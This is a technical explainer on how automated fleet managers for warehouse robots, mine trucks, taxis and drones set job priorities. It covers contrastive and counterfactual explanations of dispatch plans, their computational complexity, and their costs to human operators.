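# Explaining how automated fleet dispatch sets priorities, and what the explanations cost operators

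## How a fleet manager decides who goes first, and what explaining it costs

A fleet manager is software that runs a group of vehicles or robots as one system. It assigns jobs to vehicles, puts the jobs in order, and decides which vehicle gives way when two need the same stretch of floor or road. Warehouses, mines, hospitals and taxi services use this software because a person couldn't make these choices fast enough for hundreds of machines. A human operator still supervises the fleet, either by watching it or by responding to requests for help, and in many systems can question or override the software's decisions.

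When vehicles are scarce, serving one job first makes another wait, and choosing which job goes first is called a prioritisation decision. Such a decision can look like a mistake to the operator, for example when an urgent delivery waits while the nearest robot drives off to a routine one. The operator has to judge whether the software has gone wrong or has taken account of something the screen does not show. An explanation can help with that judgement, but it takes time and effort.

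Open-RMF is an open-source fleet manager for robots in places such as hospitals, hotels and airports. In *The State of Open-RMF*, a 2024 talk at the robotics developers' conference ROSCon, its developers said that the system should rarely surprise its operators, and that when it does, "a good explanation should be readily available". The slides list this goal under future scope.

### Warehouses, taxis, mines and drones

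Amazon has deployed a million robots in more than 300 facilities. *DeepFleet* (2025), a technical report from Amazon Robotics, describes two types of warehouse floor. On storage floors, robots dock under shelving units and carry them to workstations, where items are added or removed. On sortation floors, each robot carries one package at a time from a pickup station to the right chute. A central coordinator issues the tasks, and the robots get in each other's way enough to cause congestion and deadlock. The operator's role is easier to see in Open-RMF, software for indoor robots that its developers do not yet aim at dense warehouses. An operator can submit a task from a dashboard or take a robot out of service, in which case the software can pass that robot's queued tasks to compatible robots in the same fleet.

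Driverless taxi fleets divide the work differently. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests from cars that need help but do not monitor the cars, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. Interiano (2026) told a US senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks follow the same principle. But none of these people decides who gets the next car. Cummings, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, inferred from press reports that Waymo left scheduling to a separate dispatcher. If that still holds, the dispatcher is the operator who would ask why one rider came before another, and the ratio of agents to cars is a poor guide to how many such decisions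 one person oversees.

The evidence is much better for operators of haul trucks, the very large vehicles that carry ore and waste rock out of open-pit mines. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) reports 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022 and a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021), Chirgwin observed seven Australian control rooms over six years and worked as an operator in one of them for five months. Of the 232 tasks involved in running a mine's fleet system, the operator had some part in 122 and direct responsibility for 52. No other role was responsible for more than 17. In the autonomous operations, operators had to do something every few minutes, often while doing something else, with alarms sounding and several radio calls an hour coming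 in. Some went six hours without a break. Several who had run both conventional and autonomous fleets had expected automation to lighten their work but found that it added to it. The study relies heavily on one researcher's observations and predates the current generation of software, but it gives a fair idea of how little time operators may have to read an explanation.

There is less evidence for drones. In *HECTOR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated mixed fleets of aerial and ground robots for work such as patrol, delivery and search and rescue. The operator approves the teams that the software forms and can ask it to add a mission, cancel one, change a mission's deadline or priority, or move particular robots to a mission. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. The design gives the operator unusually direct control over priorities, but it is unclear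 whether people supervising a real drone fleet would have time to use it.

### Rules, optimisation and learned policies

Fleet managers decide who goes first by three broad kinds of logic, and what an explanation can include depends on which kind they use.

The oldest kind of dispatch method is a priority rule. Some mines tie each truck to one shovel for a whole shift. Others use the shortest-queue rule, which sends each truck to the destination with the fewest trucks waiting or on their way. *Challenges of Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Dispatching* (2020) describes this rule as one of the most popular methods of dynamic allocation. A score extends the idea by combining several quantities into one number. In Open-RMF, the software announces each new task to all the robot fleets on a site, according to *Tasks in RMF* from the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF). Every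 fleet that can do the task replies with a bid, and the task goes to the fleet whose bid has the lowest cost or the earliest finish, depending on how the site is configured. In the design described in OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, parts of which date from 2020, the cost depends on how quickly the fleet would finish the task and how much adding it would delay other tasks.

Right of way works similarly. When the planned paths of two robots conflict, Open-RMF starts a negotiation in which the fleets propose alternative routes. The default setting treats all vehicles as equal and picks the combination with the smallest total delay. A site can replace that setting. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* gives the example of an emergency task, where the software component that evaluates the proposals would always favour the high-priority robot. Which of two robots goes first in a corridor can therefore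 depend on a setting that the operator may never have seen.

Optimisation searches for the plan that best meets an objective for the whole fleet. In the simplest version, *t*(*i*, *j*) is the number of minutes vehicle *i* needs to reach job *j*, and *w*(*j*) is a weight for how much each minute of waiting matters for that job. The software assigns one vehicle to every job, and no vehicle to two jobs, so that the total of *w*(*j*) × *t*(*i*, *j*) over the assigned pairs is as small as possible.

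Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* shows the effect with human-driven cars and equal weights. Uber at first matched each rider immediately with the closest driver. In its example, two riders matched this way wait 2 and 9 minutes, 11 in total. If Uber instead holds the requests for a few seconds and matches them as a batch, each rider waits 4 minutes, 8 in total. The first rider waits two minutes longer so that the second can wait five minutes less.

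Ten jobs can be assigned to ten vehicles, one each, in 3,628,800 ways, but standard algorithms find the best assignment without checking them all. Planning for a real fleet is harder because jobs come in sequences, batteries run down and vehicles block each other. *Dynamic Dispatching for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Fleet via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classes the planning of mine operations as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. Fleet managers for such problems often settle for a good plan when time runs out, so an accurate explanation of the plan may have to include the fact that the search was cut short.

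A learned policy is decision logic produced by training, usually a neural network. The mining papers from 2020 use deep reinforcement learning. The network receives information such as the truck's location, its fuel level and the state of the mine, and selects a shovel or dump as the destination. Training in simulation adjusts the network's internal numbers so that choices that led to better results become more likely. Some networks give every destination a score, but the score comes from a great many multiplications and additions, and the reason for a high score isn't written anywhere in the program.

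The most accurate model in *DeepFleet* has 97 million adjustable numbers, and Amazon trained it on about 5 million robot-hours of movement data. It forecasts what each robot will do next from the robot's recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Over 60-second forecasts, its estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%. *DeepFleet* presents its models as a foundation for later tools such as adaptive routing and rescheduling. In its public announcement, Amazon goes further, saying that DeepFleet coordinates the robots and, by the company's own figure, improves their travel time by 10%.

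In practice, fleet managers combine these methods. A learned forecast of congestion can feed an optimiser, and a site rule about emergencies can override the optimiser's output. An explanation that covers only one of these layers may miss the one that determined which vehicle went first.

### Two vehicles and two jobs

Suppose a fleet has two free vehicles and two waiting jobs. Job A is urgent, so the site has set the fleet manager to count each minute of A's wait as three. Job B is routine, and each minute of its wait counts as one.

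| | Minutes to job A (urgent) | Minutes to job B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Vehicle 2 | 6 | 15 |

The fleet manager sends vehicle 2 to the urgent job, A, and vehicle 1 to B, although vehicle 1 is nearer to A and most people would send it there. This plan has a weighted total of 3 × 6 + 5 = 23. Sending vehicle 1 to A would leave B to vehicle 2 and raise the total to 3 × 4 + 15 = 27. The operator asks why the urgent job did not get the nearest vehicle.

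Vehicle 1 goes to job B because no other vehicle can reach B in reasonable time, even though urgent job A has the higher weight and vehicle 1 is free and closer to A than vehicle 2 is. If the customer cancelled B, vehicle 1 would go to A at once. It would also go to A if a third vehicle came free 7 minutes from B and 20 from A, because the best plan would then send vehicle 3 to B, for a total of 12 + 7 = 19. In both cases, A gets a different vehicle although its own details, and those of vehicles 1 and 2, have not changed.

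In a fleet of hundreds, these dependencies form chains. A robot may pass over a nearby job because it is covering for a second robot, which is covering for a third that has gone to charge. Each assignment also affects later ones, because it determines where the vehicle will next be free. In a mine, it may make sense to send a truck past a nearby shovel to a distant one that would otherwise stand idle. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that such dependencies expose a basic weakness in explanation methods developed for single decisions, such as classifying an image. One common method ranks the inputs that most influenced a choice. Applied to a dispatcher, it might correctly report that distance and urgency mattered but omit how the choice fits into the rest of the plan.

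### What an answer can look like

The operator wants to know why the system chose this plan and not another. A contrastive explanation compares the chosen plan with the one the operator expected, which researchers call the foil. Here the foil is sending vehicle 1 to A, which would gain A 2 minutes and lose B 10. A's minutes count three times, so the foil gains 6 points and loses 10, leaving it 4 points worse than the chosen plan. An operator who knows that A is a blood delivery can still object, and now knows to question the weight of three.

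*CE-MRS* (2024), a method for fleets of robots that share tasks, works this way. A person checks a plan before it runs and proposes a different allocation of tasks. The software derives the schedule and routes that would follow, then compares the two solutions. Sometimes the alternative is impossible because a robot lacks a capability the task requires, the tasks would run in a forbidden order, or no valid route exists. In the mine model in *Digging for Decision Trees* (2024), for example, a truck loaded with ore can go only to a stockpile and a truck loaded with waste only to a waste dump, so "why not the other one?" may have a very short answer. When the alternative is possible, the answer has to rest on how much worse the resulting plan would be.

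Finding that cost takes more care in a large fleet, because an operator's choice such as "Vehicle 1 to A" fixes one pairing and leaves all the others open. For a fair comparison, the software has to search for the best plan that includes the operator's choice and compare it with the plan it chose. If it only swaps two vehicles and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, the operator's choice can look worse than it is.

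A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have produced the alternative. In the example, A's minutes would have to count more than five times. Usage of the term varies. In *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020), team members can question an allocation "using a counterfactual", which there means an alternative allocation that they propose, in other words a foil.

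Either sort of answer is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the decision. If the screen had shown that vehicle 1 was low on charge, the explanation would have sounded reasonable and the operator would have stopped asking, but it would have been false. Such an answer also feeds automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The comparison of 27 with 23 is faithful if the fleet manager chose the plan by minimising weighted minutes. If a learned policy made the same assignment, the arithmetic would still show that the plan was the better of the two, but the network would not have calculated either total. The operator would have a justification of the result, but would not know how the network reached it or whether it would choose as well tomorrow.

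One way round this difficulty is to use logic simple enough for a person to follow without a separate explainer. The shortest-queue rule qualifies, since anyone who can see the queues and the trucks under way can check it. So does a small decision tree, which chooses through a short series of yes-or-no tests. The alternative is to leave the logic as it is and explain it afterwards. Baier and colleagues cite examples of both approaches for learned policies. Some researchers train policies as readable programs from the start, while others extract rules from a finished network to summarise its behaviour. The extracted rules can be wrong about the particular case the operator is asking about.

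Even a clear rule can produce decisions that are hard to explain. "Choose the smallest total delay" is easy to understand, but when a fleet in an Open-RMF negotiation cannot accommodate another's proposal, it replies with a set of routes it could accept, usually between 10 and 200 according to OSRF. Even an operator who knows the rule would have to go through those alternatives to say why a particular robot has stopped in a corridor.

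### Five costs

Explanations take computing time. A contrastive answer requires at least one more calculation, to find the best plan that includes the foil, the alternative the operator asked about. On a hard problem, that can take as long as calculating the original plan. The delay may not matter when a person reviews a plan before it runs, but in a moving fleet the extra calculation competes with the next round of assignments for computing time. The vehicles also keep moving while the operator types a question, so the software must keep a record of the inputs it used for each decision. Otherwise, it will explain a different decision from the one the operator asked about.

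Explanations also take up the operator's time, since the operator has to notice the oddity, ask about it, read the answer and decide what to do. Zahedi and colleagues found that explanations often grew longer when people underestimated how burdensome a task would be for their teammates, so those with the least accurate picture of the situation may have the most to read. Mine operators already lose time giving explanations themselves. All those Chirgwin interviewed had to report on their shifts manually and justify their actions, even though the fleet system could record much of the data.

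The third cost is attention taken from the rest of the fleet, which keeps moving while the operator reads about one vehicle. This can be serious even when the reading takes only seconds, because it reduces the operator's situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, why, and what is likely to happen next. Cummings and colleagues studied a related case by simulating the workload at a regional public-safety dispatch centre, which is a different job from running a private fleet. They found that even a small amount of extra work from autonomous vehicles would probably overload a single dispatcher on an ordinary day. Their model did not include explanations, which would have added to that workload.

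Expert labour is easier to overlook because it seldom appears on the operator's screen. Engineers have to build the explainer and update it whenever the fleet manager changes. Where no explainer exists, specialists reconstruct disputed decisions from logs, code and settings. Open-RMF suggests how specialised this work can be. Its default handling of right of way is written in source code that a site must replace to get different priorities, and the developers' list of complaints in the ROSCon slides includes that the system's core is hard to modify because it is so complex. Cummings and colleagues also expected dispatchers to need training after every new release of vehicle software, and an explanation that was correct for last month's version may be wrong for the current one.

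Finally, choosing a rule because it is easy to explain can reduce fleet performance. The rule "nearest vehicle to the most urgent job" needs no explainer, but in the two-vehicle example it gives a total of 27 instead of 23, about 17% worse. Those numbers were chosen to illustrate the point, and in a real fleet the gap could be far smaller or close to nothing. Performance also suffers when an operator misreads a sound plan and overrides it or, less visibly, when workers ignore the system. Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson found that the dispatch system was viewed with suspicion and under-used at two open-pit gold mines. The trucks there had human drivers, though, and distrust of a dispatch system can have many causes besides a missing explanation.

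## What theory says about the difficulty of explaining a decision

How hard it is to explain a dispatch decision depends on what the operator asks. Solving the dispatch problem once more is enough to show how much worse another plan would have been. Working out what would have had to be different for the software to choose that plan can take far longer than making the original decision.

### The weight at which two plans tie

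In the two-vehicle example, each minute of urgent job A's wait had a weight, *w*, of 3. The fleet manager's plan, which sends vehicle 2 to A and vehicle 1 to B, has a total of 6*w* + 5. The operator's foil, which sends the nearest vehicle to A, has a total of 4*w* + 15. The totals are equal when *w* = 5. The fleet manager's plan has the lower total for any smaller weight, so the nearest vehicle goes to A only when *w* is above 5.

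At 5, both plans cost 35, and the software may return either, perhaps depending on which it examines first. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) accounts for such ties by defining two kinds of explanation. A weak counterfactual explanation is a change in the inputs after which at least one of the best plans has the property the operator wanted. A strong one is a change after which all of the best plans have it. Setting *w* to 5 is only a weak explanation, so an operator who relied on it might see no difference. Setting *w* to any value above 5 is a strong explanation.

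This example has no smallest strong change, because any weight above 5 works but 5 itself does not. Software can avoid the problem by allowing only whole-number weights, so that the smallest strong change is to 6. It can also report "more than five", which is all an operator needs.

Ties can also exist in the original problem, before any change is considered. If two identical robots are equally far from a job, the one not chosen is already a best choice, so no change is needed to make it one. Kurtz and colleagues suggest explaining such cases by secondary criteria that the optimisation model leaves out. If there are none, the faithful explanation is that neither robot ranked above the other.

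The smallest change also depends on which inputs are allowed to change. In the example, changing any one of five numbers can produce a tie.

| Input | Actual value | Value at which the plans tie |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of job A | 3 | 5 |
| Vehicle 1's trip to A | 4 min | 2 min 40 s |
| Vehicle 2's trip to A | 6 min | 7 min 20 s |
| Vehicle 1's trip to B | 5 min | 9 min |
| Vehicle 2's trip to B | 15 min | 11 min |

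There is no purely mathematical way to decide whether 80 seconds of driving is a smaller change than two points of weight. Whoever builds the explainer has to choose how to measure the size of a change and which inputs count as changeable. An operator may be able to change a weight but can't move a vehicle closer, so an answer about the weight is probably more useful, even if a formula ranks it as the larger change.

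Kurtz and colleagues also define a kind of answer that is easier to compute, the relative counterfactual. It is the smallest change to the inputs that brings the cost of a plan of the desired kind down to a set multiple of the original plan's cost. That plan doesn't have to be the best one under the new inputs, which removes the hardest part of the calculation. For linear problems, where quantities can take fractional values, finding a relative counterfactual takes about as long as solving the original problem.

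A relative counterfactual can give the wrong answer to a dispatcher's question, though. Suppose the foil must cost no more than the original 23 and only *w* may change. The smallest change that works is to lower *w* to 2, since 4 × 2 + 15 = 23. But at that weight the fleet manager's plan costs 17, so the nearest vehicle still does not go to A. An operator who asked how urgent A would have to be would be told that it should be less urgent.

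### Searching for the smallest change

A dispatcher can't send half a truck, so most dispatch problems need whole-number answers. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, studied what this does to the search for weak and strong explanations. They write the search as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another. If *q* stands for the actual inputs, *p* for the changed ones and *D* for the plans with the wanted property, a weak explanation solves this problem:

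The problem is to find the *p* closest to *q* under which some plan in *D* is possible and no other possible plan costs less.

The outer problem is to choose the change. The inner problem is the whole dispatch problem, which the software has to solve again for each change it considers. Ties are assumed to be resolved in the operator's favor for a weak explanation and against the operator for a strong one.

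The difficulty comes from having to compare the operator's plan with every other plan. For problems in the class called NP, anyone can check a proposed answer quickly. Given a dispatch plan, for example, it is easy to add up the cost and see whether the total is below 25, even if finding the plan took hours. An answer to the smallest-change question is harder to check. Confirming that a certain change would have produced the operator's plan means making sure that no other plan would have cost less under the new inputs, which is itself a full dispatch problem and often an NP-hard one.

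Questions of the form "is there a change such that, for every plan, ..." belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes with NP on its first level. Engelhardt and colleagues proved that deciding whether any permitted change would work is complete for the second level, for weak and strong explanations alike. This means that the problem belongs to that level and is at least as hard as every other problem there. A fast method for it would therefore solve every problem on the second level quickly, including all of NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Unless the levels of the hierarchy turn out to coincide, there is also no fast method that can guarantee a weak explanation within any fixed multiple of the smallest change.

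The result holds even when only one constraint can change. The proof starts from a game in which an opponent bans up to *k* items, and a player then packs the remaining items, which have different values, into a bag with a weight limit. The opponent wins if the value of the best packing is below a target. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether the opponent can win is complete for the second level. Engelhardt and colleagues turned the game into a counterfactual question by letting the items' weights change. Instead of banning an item, the opponent adds the bag's capacity to its weight, so it no longer fits. The desired property is that the best packing falls short of the target, so a counterfactual explanation exists exactly when the opponent can win.

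Every change in this proof is to one inequality, the weight limit. Fleets have many constraints of that form, such as a truck's load limit or the charge a robot can use before it must return to its dock.

The question is easier when only the limit can change, such as the robot's usable charge. The software can then try whole-number values one at a time, starting with those closest to the actual value. For each value, it finds the best plan overall and the best plan with the wanted property, and it stops when the two are equally good. The same approach works for the single weight in the two-vehicle example, where 2, 4 and 1 fail before 5 succeeds.

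If only the objective can change, such as its weights for urgency or lateness, the set of possible plans stays fixed, and the software can build a list of rival plans one at a time. In the example, it starts with the weight unchanged at *w* = 3, solves the ordinary dispatch problem and finds a rival that costs 23 against the foil's 27. It then adds the condition that the foil's cost, 4*w* + 15, must not exceed the rival's, 6*w* + 5. The smallest change that satisfies this condition raises *w* to 5. Solving the dispatch problem again at that weight finds no plan that costs less than the foil's 35, so the search ends. The example takes only two rounds, but a large fleet could have a great many rivals, and each round requires solving a complete dispatch problem.

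When the constraints can change as well, a change that helps the foil may also make new rival plans possible, so the software has to track which rivals are still allowed. With several changeable constraints, this tracking became so unwieldy that Engelhardt and colleagues left the case out, judging their method intractable even for very small problems. So it is easier to tell an operator how urgent a job would have to be than how the fleet's loads, batteries and deadlines would have had to differ.

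The tests used packing problems with 10 to 40 items, in which each weight could change by up to 5%. Half of the 960 cases called for weak explanations and half for strong ones, with a limit of 10 hours each. The software found the smallest change in 668 cases. In another 250, it established that no change within the 5% limit would have produced the requested plan, which is also a useful answer. The other 42, all with 30 or 40 items, ran out of time. The method is slow for problems of this size.

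One worked case also shows that the smallest change may not be easy to understand. The best solution used three of ten items, and the researchers asked what smallest change to the weights would bring in each of the other seven. For five of them, the change left the item's own weight alone and altered the weights of other items. For another, it made small adjustments to five different weights. An operator who asked about one vehicle could likewise get a correct and minimal answer made up of tiny changes to the weights of five others.

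A faster method gives up the guarantee. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, sample many changed versions of the inputs and test each by solving the problem with and without the wanted property imposed. They then train a decision tree to approximate which changes succeed, and search the tree for the change closest to the actual inputs. On 125 packing problems that both methods solved, the median time fell from 989 seconds to 21, and the median size of the change rose by less than 3%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the new method could use fractional weights and the exact one could not.

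By these figures, explaining a decision also takes much longer than making it. At the median, the faster method tested about 2,400 changes in 21 seconds, so solving one of these packing problems takes less than a hundredth of a second, while the exact explanation took more than a quarter of an hour.

The faster method found nothing in 13 cases where the exact method had found an explanation, and it cannot prove that no explanation exists. It can, however, handle problems where several constraints can change. In tests on choosing sites for facilities that serve 50 customers, where both demands and capacities could change, it found explanations for 82 of 100 cases. No exact method can yet solve these cases, so it is unclear how close the explanations came to the smallest possible change.

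### Questions about a route

The 2025 Counterfactual Routing Competition, held at the AI conference IJCAI, produced much quicker results. In the task, a wheelchair user in Amsterdam asks why the route planner did not choose a particular route. Entrants had to find the fewest changes to the map that would make the user's route the best one. They could change a path's width, type or kerb height. A typical answer would be that the user's route would have been best if one stretch of pavement had been wider.

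*Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* (Vos and Lutz, 2026) describes a competition entry that builds up a list of rival routes, much as in the search for *w*. The solver proposes a set of map changes, and the program applies them and finds the shortest route. If that route is shorter than the user's, the solver adds a condition to rule this out. The method took 9.0 seconds on average on the final test cases, against 118.8 for the next-fastest entry. On 25 practice cases it took at most 8 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and in 21 of them it added fewer than 500 conditions.

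Their entry came only fourth for solution quality. It finds the smallest set of changes that makes the user's exact route the best, but the competition also accepted changes that led to a very similar route, and getting a similar route could sometimes require fewer changes.

Shortest-path decisions are easier to explain mainly because a proposed explanation is easier to check. To check a proposed set of map changes, the program finds the best route on the changed map with Dijkstra's algorithm, whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the map. In the packing problems, the same step requires solving an NP-hard problem. The routing question therefore drops to the first level of the hierarchy, where finding an answer may still be hard but checking one is quick. The user also specifies the whole route, whereas "vehicle 1 to A" leaves the rest of the fleet's plan open.

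The competition cases were also favourable because the users' routes were not much worse than the best ones. Vos and Lutz expect cases with a larger gap to take substantially longer. An operator may well ask about a plan that looks sensible on the screen but is far from the best once the software accounts for everything else.

Shortest-path problems with a budget, such as a limit on tolls, fall between the two kinds of problem. Engelhardt and colleagues tried 44 of these, taken from research on vehicle routing, on networks of 45 to 262 points. They looked for the smallest change, of at most 10% in each weight, that would keep a chosen point off the best route. They found an answer for 22, in 15 seconds on average and 63 at most. Five of the 22 needed no change.

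### Showing that robots will not collide

Sometimes the operator has the more basic question of whether a plan is safe to run. In a warehouse for hazardous materials, for example, a supervisor may have to confirm before the robots move that they will not collide. A single drawing of all the routes is little help, because lines cross even where two robots use the same spot at different times. A video shows the timing, but the supervisor would have to watch it very slowly to be sure that no two robots collide.

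In *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020) proposed cutting the plan into time segments so that no two robots' paths share a location within a segment. Each segment is drawn as one picture, and the supervisor only has to check that no lines meet. In their example, three robots cross a 10 × 10 grid in 23 steps, and three pictures cover the whole plan. They argue that people can check such pictures quickly because the brain detects crossing lines early in visual processing. This argument rests on neuroscience, not on a test with supervisors, and is more convincing for three robots than for thirty.

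For a finished plan, finding the smallest number of pictures is easy. The software extends the first slice until a robot enters a location that another robot has used in the same slice, then starts a new slice there. If one robot passes a junction at step 3 and another at step 6, the first slice can run to step 5 and the second has to begin at step 6. This method gives the fewest pictures because each cut comes as late as possible, leaving the least of the plan still to cover. The calculation takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the plan's size. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) extends the method to robots that move continuously and cannot stop or turn at once. For these robots, the running time grows roughly with the square of the plan's length.

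But a finished plan may need dozens of pictures, and finding a plan that needs only a few is NP-hard, even for two robots. In a plan that needs only one picture, the routes never share a location, and earlier work had shown that finding such routes is NP-hard. Ordinary collision-free planning for two robots, by contrast, takes polynomial time.

A plan that can be explained in fewer pictures can take longer to carry out. Suppose ten robots must cross a corridor 20 cells long. If they follow each other closely, they all cross in roughly 30 steps, but each robot keeps entering cells the one ahead has just left, so the plan needs about 30 pictures. If each robot waits until the one before it has cleared the corridor, ten pictures are enough, but the crossing takes about 200 steps. Almagor and Lahijanian point out that shared "highways", which some planners use to keep robots moving smoothly,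 are poorly suited to this kind of explanation.

*Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) adapts a standard planner to look for plans with fewer slices. The standard planner plans each robot's route separately, looks for collisions, and resolves each one by barring one of the two robots from that spot at that moment. The adapted planner treats an unwanted extra slice in the same way. With 30 robots on a 33 × 33 grid, one variant cut the average from about 24 slices to 6 in about the same computing time as the standard planner. However, the robots travelled further, and this variant can miss a plan that exists. Two variants designed to search more thoroughly for short explanations nearly always ran past the five-minute limit on grids of that size.

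*MAPS-X* involves a similar choice between two versions. One counts the slices only after finding a complete plan, which works well where the layout naturally allows short explanations. The other counts them while building the plan and drops any branch that exceeds the limit.

Pictures like these help a supervisor check safety but show little about priority. If one robot crosses a junction in the first picture and another crosses it in the second, the supervisor can see which went first but not why.

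### Worst cases and live control rooms

Results such as NP-hardness describe the hardest cases as problems grow. An operator's question may not be one of those cases, and a particular fleet may be too small for the growth to matter. In the routing competition, the quickest program finished in seconds even though there were a very large number of possible map changes to search. Difficulty also depends on the dispatch logic. Under the shortest-queue rule, an operator can read the smallest change straight from the queues, although a rule that simple may reduce the fleet's performance somewhat.

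How long someone can wait for an explanation depends on their work. Chirgwin's mine operators had something to do every few minutes, so they might be able to use an answer that takes 9 seconds, and perhaps one that takes 21. The exact method's 989 seconds on small packing problems would be far too slow for them, but an engineer reviewing the shift the next day could wait that long.

The theory does give good reason not to promise that the system will find the smallest change for every question within a fixed time. A live system needs a time limit and something to show when time runs out. The natural fallback is the comparison of costs. Kurtz and colleagues describe it as generally much easier to compute and recommend offering it alongside counterfactuals. The display should also distinguish "no change would have produced your plan" from "the search found no such change in time". An operator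 who mistakes the second for the first may stop questioning a weight that is wrong.

The definitions of weak and strong explanations also assume that the software always finds a best plan. A fleet manager that stops its search early might keep its old plan at *w* = 5.1 even though the foil now has the lower total. The threshold of 5 would then be mathematically correct but would not predict when the software changes its plan. Running the actual fleet manager again with the changed weight is a more faithful test, although each run tests only one value. A learned policy, which calculates no such totals, needs the same test.

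## Computer tests on plans: explaining assignments, schedules and routes

Several research tools for planned fleets answer a question by comparing the cost of the fleet manager's plan with that of the alternative the questioner had in mind. Others list the jobs that kept a vehicle busy, or test whether a small exchange would improve the plan. An answer can take from a quarter of a second to almost two hours. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as allocating desks, storage space or teams of workers, and the tests with robots involve at most four at a time.

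### Planning again with the operator's choice

*CE-MRS* needs a full description of the problem: what each robot can carry and do, how fast it travels, what each task requires, and which tasks have to wait for others. A planner uses this description to allocate tasks to robots, schedule the tasks and plan the routes. When the operator proposes a different allocation, the same scheduler and motion planner work out its schedule and routes.

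The software compares the two plans by listing every task that would move to a different robot and calculating the percentage change in the total time, the time for each task and each robot's working time. Because the full list can be long, it leaves out timing changes of 10% or less, a threshold the developers chose by simulating many foils. A fixed template turns the remaining changes into sentences.

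In one example from a simulated rescue mission, the plan sends an ambulance to clear debris and the operator proposes a dump truck instead. The software first lists both vehicles' capabilities and shows that either could do the job. It then reports that the operator's plan is 32% slower, taking 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55. The debris task alone takes 154% longer, and the software shows the vehicles' speeds beside that figure, 40 metres per second for the ambulance and 4 for the dump truck.

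The speeds are the most useful part of the answer, because 144 kilometres an hour is too fast for an ambulance crossing a disaster site. The researchers had deliberately entered this wrong value in place of the correct one, 8 metres per second (about 29 kilometres an hour). The plan was correct for the data the planner was given, and the answer exposes the error because it reports those inputs.

The percentages are less helpful and can mislead readers even when the comparison is faithful. Going from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes is an increase of 39%, not 32%. The printed figure matches the difference divided by the average of the two times, a formula that can never give more than 200%. If the software calculated the 154% in the same way, the dump truck takes nearly eight times as long over the debris, but most readers would take the figure to mean about two and a half times as long.

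The comparison is also slightly unfair to the operator, because the software does not look for a better way to divide the remaining tasks among the robots. The tests used four robots and seven tasks, and *CE-MRS* gives no running times.

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, let the solver rearrange everything else as well. They add the operator's wish to the optimisation problem as a constraint, and they penalise every departure from the original plan. For a fleet manager that minimises cost, the solver then looks for the plan that includes the foil and has the lowest value of

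α × (cost of the plan) + β × (number of changes).

If α is much larger than β, the result is the cheapest plan that includes the foil, and if β is much larger, it is the plan with the fewest changes, which is quicker to read. These plans can be quite different. Suppose the two-vehicle fleet gains a third vehicle and a second routine job, C.

| | Minutes to A (each counts three) | Minutes to B | Minutes to C |
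|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Vehicle 2 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| Vehicle 3 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

The best plan still sends vehicle 2 to A, vehicle 1 to B and vehicle 3 to C, for a total of 18 + 5 + 4 = 27. The operator again asks why vehicle 1 did not go to A. The plan with the lowest total that sends it there gives all three vehicles new jobs and totals 12 + 9 + 7 = 28. The plan with the fewest changes leaves vehicle 3 on C, sends vehicle 2 on the long drive to B and totals 12 + 15 + 4 = 31. The operator's choice therefore need add only 1 point, but an explanation based on the plan with the fewest changes, though shorter, would show an increase of 4. An operator with a good reason to favour A might accept an increase of 1 point but give up the idea if told it was 4.

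Zehtabi and colleagues measured how often the two settings disagree by asking 100 questions about each of four kinds of problem. The settings gave the same cost and the same number of changes in 67 of the 100 cases for a shared storeroom, but in only 9 for vehicle routing. In two-thirds of the routing cases, at least one of the two figures differed by 30% or more. The lowest-cost version is therefore the safer default for a fleet, even though it takes longer to read.

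The storeroom problem resembles loading a truck, and its sample output is easy to follow. Seven people share 55 units of space, and one of them, Tal, asks why there is no room for a bed that takes up 25. Including the bed would lower the total value by 13. A table shows that the bed would add 4, but seven smaller items worth 17 in total, belonging to five people including Tal, would have to be removed. A dispatcher who wanted to add a bulky order to a full truck could get a similar list of what would have to come off and whose it was.

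Producing an explanation usually took between one-tenth and ten times as long as the original calculation. It was quicker than the original for routing and slower for allocating tasks. The task allocation tests went up to 1,000 tasks within a limit of 60 seconds, but the routing tests stopped at 12 points. The routing model rules out loops that never return to the depot by listing every possible subset of the stops in advance. Each extra stop doubles the length of that list, so a working delivery fleet would need a different model.

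The answer, like the comparison of 27 with 23, is faithful only if the fleet manager minimises the stated cost. The method also assumes that the fleet manager finishes its search and that some plan can include the foil. When *CE-MRS* used the method for comparison, some foils produced only an error message.

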